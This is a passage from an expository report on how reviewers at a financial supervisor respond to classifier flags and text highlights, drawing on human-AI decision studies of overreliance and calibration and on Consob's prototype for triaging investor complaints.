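A score of 0.82 may not mean an 82% chance that something is wrong, even though it looks that way. The classifier in the earlier example had a precision of only 14%. Developers can *calibrate* scores, adjusting them so that about 80% of flags scored 0.80 deserve follow-up. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues mention calibrated probabilities as one way to help users tell likely successes from likely failures. An uncalibrated score is better left off the screen, or at least not shown in a form that resembles a percentage.

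Past precision for the same risk label, meaning the share of earlier highlights with that label that were correct, is easier to understand. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues compare trust based on such a record to trusting a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. They call it extrinsic trust because it comes from results rather than the model's reasoning. It is justified only if the past cases resemble the new ones. Precision on risk factors may be a poor guide to precision on notes to the accounts, and last year's precision may not apply after the model is retrained.

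The screen should give counts as well as a percentage. If seven of the last 50 flags deserved follow-up, the precision was 14%, but the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 7% and 26%. The argument for showing this record is conceptual, and Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues did not test how seeing the record affects people's decisions.

### Evidence for and against

Most tools mark only the text that supports the flag. In *Explaining Why*, Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022) studied what people mark when asked for both sides. They had 332 participants label the same ten film reviews as positive or negative and mark the words that supported the label. Some participants also marked words that supported the opposite label.

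The median participant in the two-sided groups marked 10% to 13% of the words as supporting the chosen label and 3.5% to 4.8% as supporting the opposite one. Ordinary one-sided marking therefore left out a fair amount of contrary evidence, even though people agreed almost unanimously on the labels. In two of the groups, more than 70% of participants marked the same word for both sides at least once. For example, "interesting" supports a positive label on its own but a negative one as part of "not very interesting".

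S2 can also be read both ways. The right of return is a reason to question revenue, but disclosing it is a sign of candour. The passage contains no other strong evidence against the flag, because the best rebuttal would be in the notes. Marking the evidence for and against the flag in a single passage could therefore make the case against a company look stronger than it is, unless the screen also shows where else to look.

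Sullivan and colleagues found that marking evidence for one side took about 2.5 times as long as labelling alone, and marking it for both sides took about 3.8 times as long. They studied how people mark evidence, not how reviewers use it, so their results don't show that a two-sided display leads to better decisions.

#### The marking tool changes the marks

The study also matters to a supervisor whose examiners mark passages to train or test a classifier. How much people marked depended heavily on the interface and little on the instructions. In the final phase, participants who could drag across several words marked a median of 14.2% of the text, while those who had to click each word marked 5.7%, or 4.5% if they were told to mark "words" instead of "words and phrases". People who could drag tended to mark whole phrases such as "worst movie I have seen". Those who could only click tended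 to mark "worst movie", or just "worst" when told to mark words.

Agreement on which words to mark was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. So two groups of examiners could produce quite different highlights because one group could drag to select text and the other could only click on words. An examiner who could only click might mark "return" and "unsold" but leave out "may".

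### Showing what users find relevant

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, tried to make highlights easier to use by predicting which words people would consider relevant. Their classifier labelled film reviews as positive or negative with 85.2% accuracy. LIME picked the ten most important words in each review, and the screen coloured them blue if they pointed to a positive label or red if negative, with darker shades for more important words. A second model, trained on people's choices, then greyed out the words that users would probably consider irrelevant, such as "this" and "to".

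In the first experiment, 118 crowd workers judged 20 reviews. A control group saw the original highlights. Two other groups first gave their views on ten sample reviews, one by naming relevant words and the other by critiquing the words LIME had picked, and then saw highlights tailored to their answers. These two groups found the AI more useful than the control group did and felt they understood it better, but they also found the work more mentally demanding. Their decisions were not significantly more accurate.

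People who critiqued LIME's choices approved an average of 51.9 different words, while those who had to name words themselves came up with only 11.1, mostly positive ones. The model trained on the named words had so little to learn from that it sometimes greyed out useful words, including "best". If a supervisor wants examiners to teach a tool what is relevant, asking them to correct its suggestions may work better than asking them to name words themselves, though they would then see the tool's suggestions first.

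A second experiment, with 161 people, used the combined views of a panel from the first experiment. The researchers chose the test reviews so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. The table shows the results for people who saw randomly chosen reviews.

| | Original highlights | Selective highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreement with wrong predictions | 44.4% | 31.5% |
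| Agreement with correct predictions | about 94% | about 95% |

The last row follows from the other two because half the predictions were wrong. The first two differences were statistically significant. Selective highlights reduced *overreliance* (accepting a model's output when it is wrong) without making people more suspicious of correct predictions. People's agreement with the model depended more on whether it was correct, as it should when trust is justified.

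However, accuracy didn't improve significantly for other participants in the second experiment, who judged the same 20 reviews as in the first. If anything, it was slightly worse. These participants still felt that they understood the AI better, so a supervisor can't use that feeling as evidence of better decisions.

Selective highlights could also hide faults in a supervisor's classifier. If the classifier relied on a company's name, the second model would probably grey out the name as irrelevant and leave S2 in colour. Lai and colleagues greyed words out instead of removing the marks because they recognise this conflict with faithfulness. For people looking for faults in a model, they suggest emphasising words that a user would find surprising instead. A supervisor could highlight the relevant words for reviewers and the surprising ones for its technical staff.

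### Two versions of the same flag

A bare flag on the invented passage might look like this, with the sentence in red:

> Revenue may be overstated. Risk score: 0.82
>
> "The increase includes sales to two distributors that may return unsold goods."

The reviewer could take the score as a probability and the sentence highlighted in red as the misstatement. A fuller card would show the same classifier output along with the information the reviewer needs to question it.

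| Part of the card | Text |
|---|---|
| Possible risk | Revenue may be overstated. This is a reason to look, not a finding. |
| Evidence | "The increase includes sales to two distributors that may return unsold goods." Without this sentence, the passage would not have raised a flag. |
| Why it could matter | If the distributors return the goods, the company may have counted some revenue too early. |
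| Not checked | The note on returns, the distributor contracts, and any goods returned after the year end. |
| What would rebut it | A note showing that the company set aside a sensible amount for returns, or evidence that these sales were a small part of the increase. |
| Past record | Reviewers followed up 7 of the last 50 flags for this risk. |

The fuller card's design is inferred from the findings about over-interpretation and the argument for showing a track record. None of these studies tested a card like it. Examiners could write the standard wording for each risk once, including the usual rebuttals, so that a language model doesn't have to generate it for every flag. The "not checked" line would still have to reflect what the program had read.

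The extra text also takes time to read. At 30 seconds per card, the 575 flags in the earlier example would add almost five hours to the 96 the reviewer already needs. That time is worthwhile if the card directs the reviewer straight to the note on returns, but reviewers may stop reading lines that look the same on every flag. To find out whether the card helps, a supervisor could test each version with flags from both the real and the weakened classifier, leaving out the past record so that it doesn't reveal the answer. The supervisor could then see which version leads reviewers to follow up fewer of the bad flags without dropping the good ones.

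## What highlights do to reviewers' accuracy and speed

Reviewers can err by accepting an incorrect flag (overreliance) or rejecting a correct one (underreliance). A single accuracy figure combines both errors, so it can improve while one of them becomes much more common.

In an invented example, suppose reviewers judge 100 flags. Of these, 70 are right, meaning the passage deserves follow-up, and 30 are wrong.

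| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags accepted, out of 70 | 56 | 66 |
| Wrong flags rejected, out of 30 | 18 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 74% | 76% |
| Underreliance | 20% | 6% |
| Overreliance | 40% | 67% |

A supervisor that measured only accuracy would probably adopt the highlights. But these reviewers have mostly become readier to accept any flag, and this raises their accuracy only because most of the flags are right. If $p$ is precision, $u$ is underreliance and $o$ is overreliance, then

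$$\text{accuracy} = p\,(1-u) + (1-p)(1-o)$$

If reviewers responded the same way to flags from the earlier classifier, which had a precision of 14%, highlights would lower their accuracy from 63% to 42%. Of its 575 flags, they would accept about 11 more of the 80 correct ones and 132 more of the 495 incorrect ones than without highlights. If reviewers respond this way, highlights improve accuracy only when more than about 65% of flags are correct.

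Psychologists use a measure called d′ ("d-prime") to separate people's ability to tell two things apart from their general willingness to say yes:

$$d' = z(\text{share of right flags accepted}) - z(\text{share of wrong flags accepted})$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of zero. In the example, d′ is about 1.1 both with and without highlights, so reviewers with highlights are hardly any better at telling right flags from wrong ones than reviewers without them.

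Overreliance is also hard to measure because a reviewer might have made the same mistake without the flag. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) describes a remedy from earlier research, in which people give their own answer before they see the model's. Researchers can then count how often people give up a right answer after seeing a wrong prediction.

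### Staff who check documents for classified information

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023) gave derivative classifiers software suggestions, some of which were wrong. Derivative classifiers are technical experts who compare documents with a classification guide to decide whether they contain classified information. Like a supervisor's reviewers, they know their subject, often read long documents and can do serious harm by missing one passage.

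In the first experiment, 14 experts each judged 24 excerpts of about ten lines, 16 of which contained classified information. Half the excerpts came with a correct suggestion, a quarter with a wrong one and a quarter with none. Some suggestions came from a machine-learning model that had learned which terms set classified documents apart. It displayed a score and a list of terms, and highlighted those terms in the text. The others came from a program that used rules from the classification guide.

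Correct suggestions raised the experts' d′ and wrong ones lowered it. The most worrying result is that when the machine-learning display labelled classified excerpts "Unclassified", the experts' accuracy was 25% lower than on classified excerpts with no suggestion. The researchers had created the wrong suggestions by changing the verdict and leaving the same terms highlighted, so the experts missed more classified information even though the model's key terms were marked.

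When the rule-based program wrongly suggested "Unclassified", it showed no highlights, and accuracy didn't fall significantly. Stites and colleagues concluded that extra information made the experts more likely to go along with a wrong suggestion. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show that the highlights were responsible, because the machine-learning display also included a score and a list of terms. They also didn't report a significant difference between the two kinds of wrong suggestion. The evidence is weak because each expert saw only four classified excerpts with a wrong suggestion.

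The second experiment was closer to real work but even smaller. Seven experts read documents of 1 to 113 pages, with suggestions only from the rule-based program. The screen highlighted the terms that had triggered each rule, and the experts could click an annotation to jump to the text.

The experts were right about twice as often on classified documents with a correct suggestion as without one, and their correct decisions took 42% less time. The program may have been right mainly on easier documents, which would exaggerate both gains. Accuracy was 14% higher with wrong suggestions than with none, but the margin of error ran from 85% lower to 113% higher, so we can learn almost nothing from this result about overreliance.

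Correct suggestions saved no time on unclassified documents, probably because an expert can stop after finding a secret but has to keep reading to be sure there isn't one. In the first experiment, the experts took longer to clear an unclassified excerpt when the software had wrongly labelled it classified.

If the same pattern held for company reports, highlights would save little time, because most flags are false alarms. A 42% cut in the ten minutes a reviewer spends on each of the 80 correct flags, with no cut for the 495 false alarms, would save less than six of the 96 hours.

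The experts in the second experiment were also more confident when they accepted a wrong "Unclassified" suggestion than when they correctly rejected one. A supervisor therefore can't rely on reviewers' doubts to find the decisions that need a second look.

### Legal staff who check contracts

Hashemi Chaleshtori and her colleagues recruited people online who had degrees in administration and law and worked in legal functions. Each participant read non-disclosure agreements and decided whether each one supported a statement, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The agreements in the dataset average about 1,650 words, and participants had seven minutes per statement.

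Before answering, participants could reveal the prediction and confidence of Flan-T5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters that the researchers had fine-tuned until it was right on about 89% of test cases. One group then saw highlights on the most important words, chosen by a gradient method, and answered again. The fairest comparison is with a group that had the same help and feedback but no highlights.

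| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the model was right | 84.2% | 87.0% |
| Right when the model was wrong | 26.9% | 14.8% |
| F1 score, compared with the model alone | 10.7 points lower | 9.6 points lower |

This looks like the invented example, with a small gain on correct predictions and a large loss on wrong ones. But the model made few mistakes, so the second row probably compares about 7 right answers out of 26 with 4 out of 27, a difference that could easily be chance.

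The changes between people's first and second answers are more informative. After seeing highlights, participants corrected 11 wrong answers where the model was right. They also abandoned 18 right answers, including 15 where the model was also right. These counts are too large to come from the highlight group alone, so they probably include people who saw similar training examples with highlights. The published breakdown also leaves out cases where both the model and the first answer were wrong. No one in the study answered twice without an explanation, so some people may have changed their answers simply because they had a second chance.

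Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues concluded that the model's help, with or without explanations, didn't let people work faster while deciding equally well. In a smaller follow-up, highlights helped some participants find the relevant clause even though they had been warned that the model was probably wrong. In the invented passage, a highlight on S2 could likewise direct the reviewer to the right of return even if the revenue turned out to be correct.

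The follow-up also exposed a problem with the answer key. One researcher rechecked 29 hard cases and changed the official answer in 11 of them. The participants' F1 score on those cases rose from 34.9% to 79.4%. The recheck favoured the participants, because the researcher changed an answer only after agreeing with a participant's reasoning. Still, a supervisor that measures overreliance against an unreliable answer key could count good judgement as a mistake.

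The researchers also tested whether software could pick out the predictions most likely to be wrong, so that people could check only those. A perfect selector would have cut the estimated reading time for the test set from 123 hours to 14. The best selector tested, based on GPT-3.5, found only 30% of the model's errors. Adding the highlighted words to the selectors' input made them slightly worse. Newer language models might do better, but a supervisor would need to measure how many errors they miss before using them to skip reviews.

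### How highlights make a prediction more persuasive

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested highlights on a task that people do badly. Crowd workers decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or written to deceive. The classifier, a linear support vector machine, was an older method that used word counts here and was right 87% of the time. In each condition, 80 workers judged 20 reviews each.

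| What workers saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Prediction and shaded words | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Shading the words alongside a prediction improved accuracy by more than ten percentage points. But workers could have reached 87% accuracy by following every prediction, so the gain doesn't show that the shading helped them spot the model's mistakes.

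The published figures make it possible to check. Workers who saw the prediction and shaded words agreed with the model 78.7% of the time. Both their agreement and their accuracy include the cases where they followed a correct prediction. The two figures differ only in the 13% of cases where the model was wrong, so the share of wrong predictions that they followed was

$$o = \frac{0.787 - 0.725 + 0.13}{2 \times 0.13} \approx 74\%$$

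By the same calculation, they followed about 79% of correct predictions. This was only slightly higher than the rate for wrong predictions, and Lai and Tan found no statistically significant difference between the two rates in this condition.

Workers followed 73.4% of predictions when the screen shaded randomly chosen words, significantly more than when they saw the prediction alone. The real shading raised agreement further, so it carried some information. A supervisor could add a random-highlight condition to its own trial. If reviewers accept nearly as many flags with random highlights as with real ones, most of the effect comes from having highlights at all.

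Lai and Tan's experiment is also relevant to the line on past precision in the fuller flag card. Workers followed the model more often when they were told it was 50% accurate than when they were given no accuracy figure. Adding that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times" largely removed this effect. That supports writing "7 of the last 50 flags" instead of a percentage alone, although the test used crowd workers and false accuracy figures.

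A study can make explanations look more useful than they are by its choice of comparison. Hashemi Chaleshtori and her colleagues reviewed eight earlier experiments on decisions about text and counted explanations as helpful in four. One of the four is Lai and Tan's, which the review says compared explanations with a statement of the model's accuracy. In that comparison, people did slightly worse with the shaded words than with the accuracy statement.

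The same review reports that Bansal and colleagues (2021) also used a demanding baseline, showing people predictions from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, along with its calibrated confidence. Adding LIME highlights or reasons written by people didn't improve their joint performance with the model. In another experiment in the review, by Si and colleagues (2024), explanations from ChatGPT and retrieved passages didn't help people check whether statements were true. These results suggest that a supervisor should compare highlights with a plain statement of how reliable the flags are. However, the selective highlights described earlier did reduce overreliance in one group of crowd workers.

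### When people override a prediction

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they worked with a model. Half of them guessed people's professions from online biographies. They first answered alone, then saw the same biographies again with a prediction from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Some predictions came with LIME highlights. Others came with two similar biographies, each shown with the model's prediction and the person's real profession.

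| Before seeing the prediction | Right in the end, with highlights | Right in the end, with similar biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Person right, model wrong | 7 of 17 | 15 of 20 |
| Person wrong, model right | 13 of 18 | 14 of 24 |
| Both right | 45 of 47 | 41 of 41 |
| Both wrong | 2 of 22 | 4 of 19 |

In 17 cases, people using highlights were right at first and the model was wrong, and in 10 of these they ended up with the wrong answer. One participant described the approach as "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more. The two similar biographies shown as examples were below the text, so people could read the text first and ignore the examples if they were already sure. Seeing that the model had been wrong on both examples often led people to reject its prediction.

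A supervisor could try the same thing by showing two similar passages from past reports and what reviewers found when they followed them up. The evidence is weak because only 13 people did this task, and most of the study's participants had experience with machine learning. In Lai and Tan's experiment, showing similar reviews helped less than shading words, but the screen didn't show the model's past mistakes.

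Participants overrode a prediction mainly because they already had a strong view, disagreed with the importance given to certain features, or saw a sign that the model was unreliable. Some, for example, discounted predictions when the explanation gave a lot of weight to gender. Chen and colleagues didn't report how often those particular overrides were right, and they cautioned that an override for any of these reasons could be a mistake.

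A model can give a bad reason for a correct prediction. In a few cases, participants had the same correct answer as the model but abandoned it, mainly because they disagreed with something in the explanation. Likewise, a passage flagged because of the company's name may still deserve follow-up, so the reviewer would need to read the rest of the passage before dismissing the flag.

### What happens to text without highlights

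A highlight also affects how people read the text around it. In August 2018, for *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) asked 480 crowd workers to predict what share of other people would call each of a set of comments from Wikipedia discussion pages toxic, choosing from four bands. The model was a recurrent network that worked much like the generator and encoder described earlier. The researchers deliberately chose many comments that it got wrong, and it picked the right band only 37.5% of the time.

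| What workers saw | Right band | Band too low | Band too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

Carton and colleagues call the middle two columns false negatives and false positives. Each row adds up to about 100%, so the columns appear to count every rating that was too low or too high, including small misjudgements.

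None of the differences in accuracy was significant, but highlights alone led workers to underrate toxicity more often and overrate it less often. The researchers suspect that workers concentrated on the highlighted words and missed toxic content elsewhere, which is likely but unconfirmed because the experiment didn't track what people read. A simpler tool that highlighted toxic words from a fixed list produced much the same results.

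The model usually highlighted nothing when it classified a comment as nontoxic. Workers who saw explanations tended to agree more with these "nontoxic" predictions and less with "toxic" ones. They could dispute a highlighted word but had nothing specific to question when no words were highlighted. A reviewer could likewise trust the unmarked pages of an annual report too readily, when the classifier may have missed a risk there.

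An invented example shows when highlighting would do harm. Suppose reviewers notice 60% of the relevant passages without highlights. With highlights, they notice 95% of the relevant passages the tool marks, but only 20% of those it misses.

| Relevant passages that the tool marks | Found without highlights | Found with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 80% |
| 20% | 60% | 35% |

The highlights help if the tool marks more than about 53% of the relevant passages. They probably help with familiar risks and hurt with new ones, such as credit default swaps before they were a known risk. A supervisor can estimate the real percentages by giving reviewers old reports with known problems, including some the tool left unmarked.

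#### The quality of the highlights and the time they save

*Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019) varied the quality of the highlights. Crowd workers decided whether research abstracts described studies of older adults, whether they described technology for online social interaction, and whether Amazon reviews were about books. Other workers had marked the text beforehand, and two of the researchers had judged which highlights were useful. Depending on the group, 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the documents had useful highlights. Other groups saw no highlights or a combination of several people's marks.

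Highlights didn't significantly improve accuracy over plain text on any of the tasks, even when they were useful on every document. Misleading highlights probably lowered accuracy a lot. On the abstracts about technology, workers had an F1 score of 0.717 with plain text. In the group where a third of the documents had useful highlights, the score on documents with misleading highlights was 0.178. Those documents may have been unusually hard, so the highlights may not account for the whole drop.

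Combining several people's marks was more promising. Using darker highlights for words that more people had marked gave slightly higher F1 scores than plain text on all three tasks, probably because useful marks outnumbered misleading ones. A supervisor could combine highlights from several methods in the same way, but methods that all relied on the same faulty classifier could still highlight the same wrong words.

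Good highlights saved time in a second experiment, which used long abstracts about technology. When workers saw six abstracts per page, useful highlights on 83% of the documents cut the median decision time by 44%, from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds. With more pages and fewer abstracts on each, the saving was 34%. Median accuracy stayed at 67% in both versions. However, only 23% of the workers offered the six-abstract pages without highlights completed the first page, compared with 41% of those offered highlights. The workers who continued without highlights may have been more diligent, which makes the comparison less reliable.

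Workers also spent only one to five seconds longer on long documents than on short ones, even when the long ones had more than three times as much text. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that people may rely more on highlights in longer documents. The long documents were only a few hundred words, so the effect could be much stronger, or quite different, in an annual report.

Workers were slower when a third of the documents had useful highlights than when none did. The researchers think workers learned to ignore the highlights when all of them were useless, but couldn't when some were worth reading. A supervisor's tool will almost certainly produce a mix of useful and useless highlights.

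In a third experiment, three programs, two of them based on BERT, chose the highlights. These highlights didn't improve accuracy either, and only 18% to 62% of them were useful, depending on the program and the task. One program looked for supporting text even when the document contained none, so it sometimes highlighted misleading passages. A modern language model may choose better passages, but a supervisor should still let it return no quotation when it finds no evidence.

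### Rare risks, long reports and trained investigators

Researchers usually choose test cases so that what people are looking for is common, because otherwise they would need a great many cases to measure anything. The mix of cases in these experiments was therefore very different from the one a supervisor's reviewers would see.

| | Texts that contained what people were looking for | Suggestions that were wrong |
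|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tan | About 50% | 13% |
| Stites and colleagues, first experiment | 67% | 33% |
| Carton and colleagues | About 50% | 62.5% |
| Invented supervisor | 1% | 86% |

People tend to miss things they rarely encounter, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Stites and her colleagues worry that a model's remaining errors could become harder to notice as it gets more accurate. When most of a supervisor's flags are false alarms, the rare event is a flag that deserves follow-up, and reviewers who have dismissed 20 flags in a row may dismiss the 21st too quickly. The experiments focus on overreliance, but underreliance could be the greater danger for a supervisor.

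Long reports also differ from most of the texts in these experiments, which were short enough to read in a few minutes. The exceptions were documents of up to 113 pages, read by seven experts. People could judge most of the short texts from the text alone, whereas a reviewer has to check S2 against other evidence. Saving 20 seconds of reading makes little difference to that work, but a highlight that directs the reviewer to the note on returns could save much more time.

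Experience might protect trained investigators from some overreliance. Chen and her colleagues cite research on child welfare in which less experienced caseworkers followed an algorithm's risk scores more closely than senior staff, who did more of their own checking. But in the first experiment, wrong suggestions lowered d′ even for the experienced experts who looked for classified information. They hadn't used the software before, so they may have learned its weaknesses with practice.

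Because risks are rare, a supervisor's own trial would also have to be large. The trial would need about 54 wrong flags for each version of the screen to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in overreliance from 40% to 67% in the invented example. It would need about 85 right flags for each version to have the same chance of detecting the fall in underreliance from 20% to 6%. At a precision of 14%, reviewers would have to judge around 600 flags with highlights and another 600 without to reach that number of right flags. These figures assume that judgements are independent, so a trial in which a few reviewers each judge many flags would need more.

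## Controls for accepting, rejecting and correcting a flag

Most of the experiments on highlights asked people to choose between fixed answers, such as "genuine" and "deceptive". Two buttons marked "accept" and "reject" are too coarse for a reviewer of company reports, because the reviewer would click "reject" for both a reasonable flag that turned out to be harmless and a flag raised for a bad reason. Suppose the tool flags the invented passage for "revenue may be overstated", and the reviewer finds a note showing that the company set aside a sensible amount for returns. The reviewer clicks "reject" because the company doesn't need a letter, even though S2, the sentence about returnable goods, was worth checking and only the note could settle the matter. The reviewer would click the same button if the classifier had raised the flag because of the company's name.

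In an invented example, reviewers accept 40 of 100 flags and reject the other 60 for these reasons.

| Reason for rejecting the flag | Flags |
|---|---|
| The notes to the accounts settled the matter | 25 |
| The passage did signal the risk, but the tool highlighted the wrong words | 10 |
| The passage signalled a different risk | 15 |
| Nothing in the passage deserved a look | 10 |

Precision is 40% if the supervisor counts only accepted flags as correct, but 75% if it counts every passage that deserved a flag for the named risk. With only accept and reject buttons, the supervisor would see just the first figure and could drop a tool it would have kept had it seen the second.

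### A control for each kind of disagreement

The screen should let the reviewer judge the flag, the highlight and the next step separately. Each case below needs its own control and its own stored data.

| What the reviewer thinks | Control | Data to store |
|---|---|---|
| The flag and the highlight are both right | Confirm both, then choose a next step | Both verdicts and the next step |
| The flag is right but the highlight is wrong | Mark other words and keep the flag | Old and new highlights, with their positions |
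| The passage signals another risk | Add a label, with a verdict on the first one | Both labels and the words that support each |
| More context is needed | Mark as "needs checking" | The open question, where to look, who will look and by when |
| The flag deserved a look, but other evidence answers it | Mark as "checked, no action" | Where that evidence is |
| Nothing deserved a look | Mark as "no signal" | A reason from a short list |
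| The tool missed a passage | Select any text and add a flag | The text, its position, the label and the classifier score it had received |

Suppose the tool flags the passage but highlights S3, the covenant breach. The reviewer keeps the flag and moves the highlight to S2. If the tool had marked "return unsold goods" and left out "may", the reviewer would only extend the highlight by a word. Storing both the original and corrected positions lets technical staff distinguish a tool that picks the wrong sentence from one that highlights too little of the right sentence.

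Without this control, a supervisor could reject a correct flag because of a bad highlight. *To Err Is AI!* (Bharos, 2022) cites research in which people trusted a system less when its reasoning differed from theirs, even though its predictions were correct. In the study by Chen and colleagues, some participants abandoned a correct answer for much the same reason.

S3 also shows why adding a label is safer than replacing one. A covenant breach is a sign of distress, so the reviewer might change the label from "revenue may be overstated" to "financial distress". That would erase a correct flag, because S2 still supports the first label.

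If the note on returns is in a separate document, the reviewer can't decide on the flag until they have read it. When the only options are "accept" and "reject", they have to guess or leave the flag open without explanation. A "needs checking" status avoids this, but reviewers can also use it to put off difficult flags, so each flag with that status needs a person's name and a date.

Missed passages are the hardest to correct because a reviewer has to read unflagged text to find them. Suppose the notes contain a sixth sentence, S6: "In January, distributors returned goods worth 6% of annual revenue." The classifier scored it 0.55, below the 0.70 threshold. A reviewer who notices S6 while checking S2 can select it and add a flag. In the earlier example with 10,000 passages, the classifier missed 20 and correctly left 9,405 unflagged, so a reviewer picking unflagged passages at random would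 read about 470 for each one that deserved a flag. Reading passages that scored just below the threshold would probably find more misses for the same effort, but it wouldn't catch a risk that the classifier had scored close to zero.

### Consob's experiment with complaints and websites

Consob's press release *Intelligenza artificiale e vigilanza sui mercati finanziari* (2025) says that AI must remain subordinate to human assessment and that decisions and results must be fully traceable and explainable. *Sperimentazione dell'IA nell'azione di contrasto della CONSOB agli abusivismi finanziari* (Trerotola, Boghi and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can work on screen. It describes a prototype, from an experiment Consob began in 2024, that helps staff find firms offering investment or crypto-asset services without authorisation. Consob received 138 complaints about such firms in 2014 and 1,963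 in 2025.

The prototype processes investor complaints and the websites they name, not corporate disclosures. Its error rates may not carry over to company reports, because investors who complain usually want the regulator to know what went wrong, while a company writing its annual report may not. The controls are still relevant because staff had to check what a program had extracted from prose.

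#### From complaint to report

The program first converts each complaint to text, using optical character recognition (OCR) for scans and screenshots. It then analyses the text in two ways.

The first uses lists of keywords drawn from staff experience. The program looks for a word for an activity, such as "trading", and a word for a product, such as "commodity", anywhere in the same sentence. Staff can update the lists without help from developers, and an operator who doubts a result can see which pair of words produced it.

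The program ignores pairs in sentences that contain a negation, such as "we do not provide investment services". Trerotola and colleagues explain that unauthorised firms often put such disclaimers at the foot of their websites, and that they didn't want the software to clear a site because of one. The rule makes sense for these websites but would be risky for company reports, where a supervisor wants to find sentences like "the group did not meet its interest-cover covenant".

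The second analysis uses a large language model from OpenAI, initially GPT-4o, to fill in a form whose fields developers describe in ordinary language. For example, one field records whether the complaint mentions advertising. If an investor reports signing up after a Facebook advertisement promised a guaranteed €200 a month, the model should enter "true".

The model must also justify each entry in words. Trerotola and colleagues warn that these justifications are constructed afterwards and don't faithfully reflect the model's inner process. They treat the justifications as an aid for checking an entry, not as a formal explanation. The justifications also don't explain the prototype's main decision, which is whether a complaint falls within Consob's remit, because keywords determine that and the language model only adds details.

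If a complaint is relevant, the program analyses the website it names in a similar way. The operator then validates the result, corrects extraction errors and adds notes. The operator can ask for a report only after this step. The program drafts the report by filling in templates, and the operator can still revise it. This order matters because a mistake is easier to spot in a list of fields than in a finished document.

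#### Samples and accuracy

The first tests, in April 2024, covered 20 complaints and 58 websites. Between May and September, Consob tested the complete prototype on 89 other complaints and 85 websites. One Consob operator ran the tests, and the developers used the feedback to revise the keywords every week and refine the model's instructions.

The published error rates come from comparing the prototype's classifications of 78 complaints with an operator's. The prototype agreed with the operator on 67 of them, an accuracy of 86%. All 11 errors were false negatives, relevant complaints that the prototype labelled as outside Consob's remit.

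The absence of false positives is weak evidence that the prototype can reject irrelevant complaints, because only about five of the 78 complaints were irrelevant. This estimate follows from the 85% recall and 11 misses, which imply roughly 73 relevant complaints. A program that wrongly labelled a third of irrelevant complaints as relevant would still have a 13% chance of producing no false positives among five. A program that labelled every complaint as relevant would have been about 94% accurate, which is higher than the prototype's accuracy.

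An operator who reviewed only the complaints the prototype labelled relevant would have found every label correct and never seen the 11 relevant ones it missed. If the complaints Consob received in 2025 resembled this sample, the prototype would have missed about 277 of them.

Besides judging whether a complaint is relevant, the prototype decides which law applies, the European Union's MiFID rules on investment services or its MiCAR rules on crypto-assets. It wrongly put four complaints under MiFID. It never wrongly called a complaint relevant, so those four must have been relevant under MiCAR. An operator asked only to accept or reject "relevant" could have accepted all four without correcting the legal label.

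#### Errors in the extracted details

The language model extracted some details much more reliably than others.

| Field | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 99% | 97% |
| Names of contacts | 100% | 92% |
| Websites | 87% | 95% |
| Firms or people reported | 81% | 83% |
| How the firm first made contact | 80% | 89% |

A separate count of error types is less favourable. It covers 2,319 items, compared with the 443 extracted in the fields above, so it presumably includes many other fields.

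| Result | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,260 | 54.3% |
| Not extracted | 524 | 22.6% |
| Wrong or attributed to the wrong party | 444 | 19.1% |
| Incomplete | 63 | 2.7% |
| Made up by the language model | 22 | 0.9% |
| Wrong format | 6 | 0.3% |

About half of the mistakes were omissions, and only 2% were invented details, the error people worry about most with language models. Operators can't correct an omission by accepting or rejecting what is on the screen, so they need a way to add the missing detail.

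Some errors may arise before the text reaches the language model. Trerotola and colleagues estimate that the text-extraction program preserved about 81% of the text in scanned documents, compared with 99% in ordinary PDFs. If the program misreads one letter of a web address, the model can copy the error exactly. An operator can catch this only by looking at the original image, so the screen should show that image beside the extracted text.

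In a small repeatability test, apparently of five complaints run three times each, the decision on relevance never changed, but the extracted details did. The lists of details from repeated runs overlapped by only 0.37 on the usual scale, where identical lists score 1. An operator who reopened a case and ran the program again might therefore see different details from those already approved, so the system has to keep the version the operator saw.

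#### The 5.63 seconds

The paper gives an average "assisted processing time" of 5.63 seconds per complaint, with 0.82 seconds for extracting the text and 4.81 seconds for the language model. This total includes no time for human work, and the paper does not compare it with the time taken without assistance.

The error count gives a rough estimate of how much correction is left to the operator. If all 2,319 items came from the 78 complaints, each complaint had an average of about 30 items to check, of which nearly 14 were wrong or missing. If each correction took ten seconds, the operator would spend more than two minutes correcting a complaint that the program had processed in less than six seconds. That might still be faster than filling in a blank form. Consob plans to compare throughput with and without the software once the software is running on Consob's own systems.

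### Judging the passage before seeing the flag

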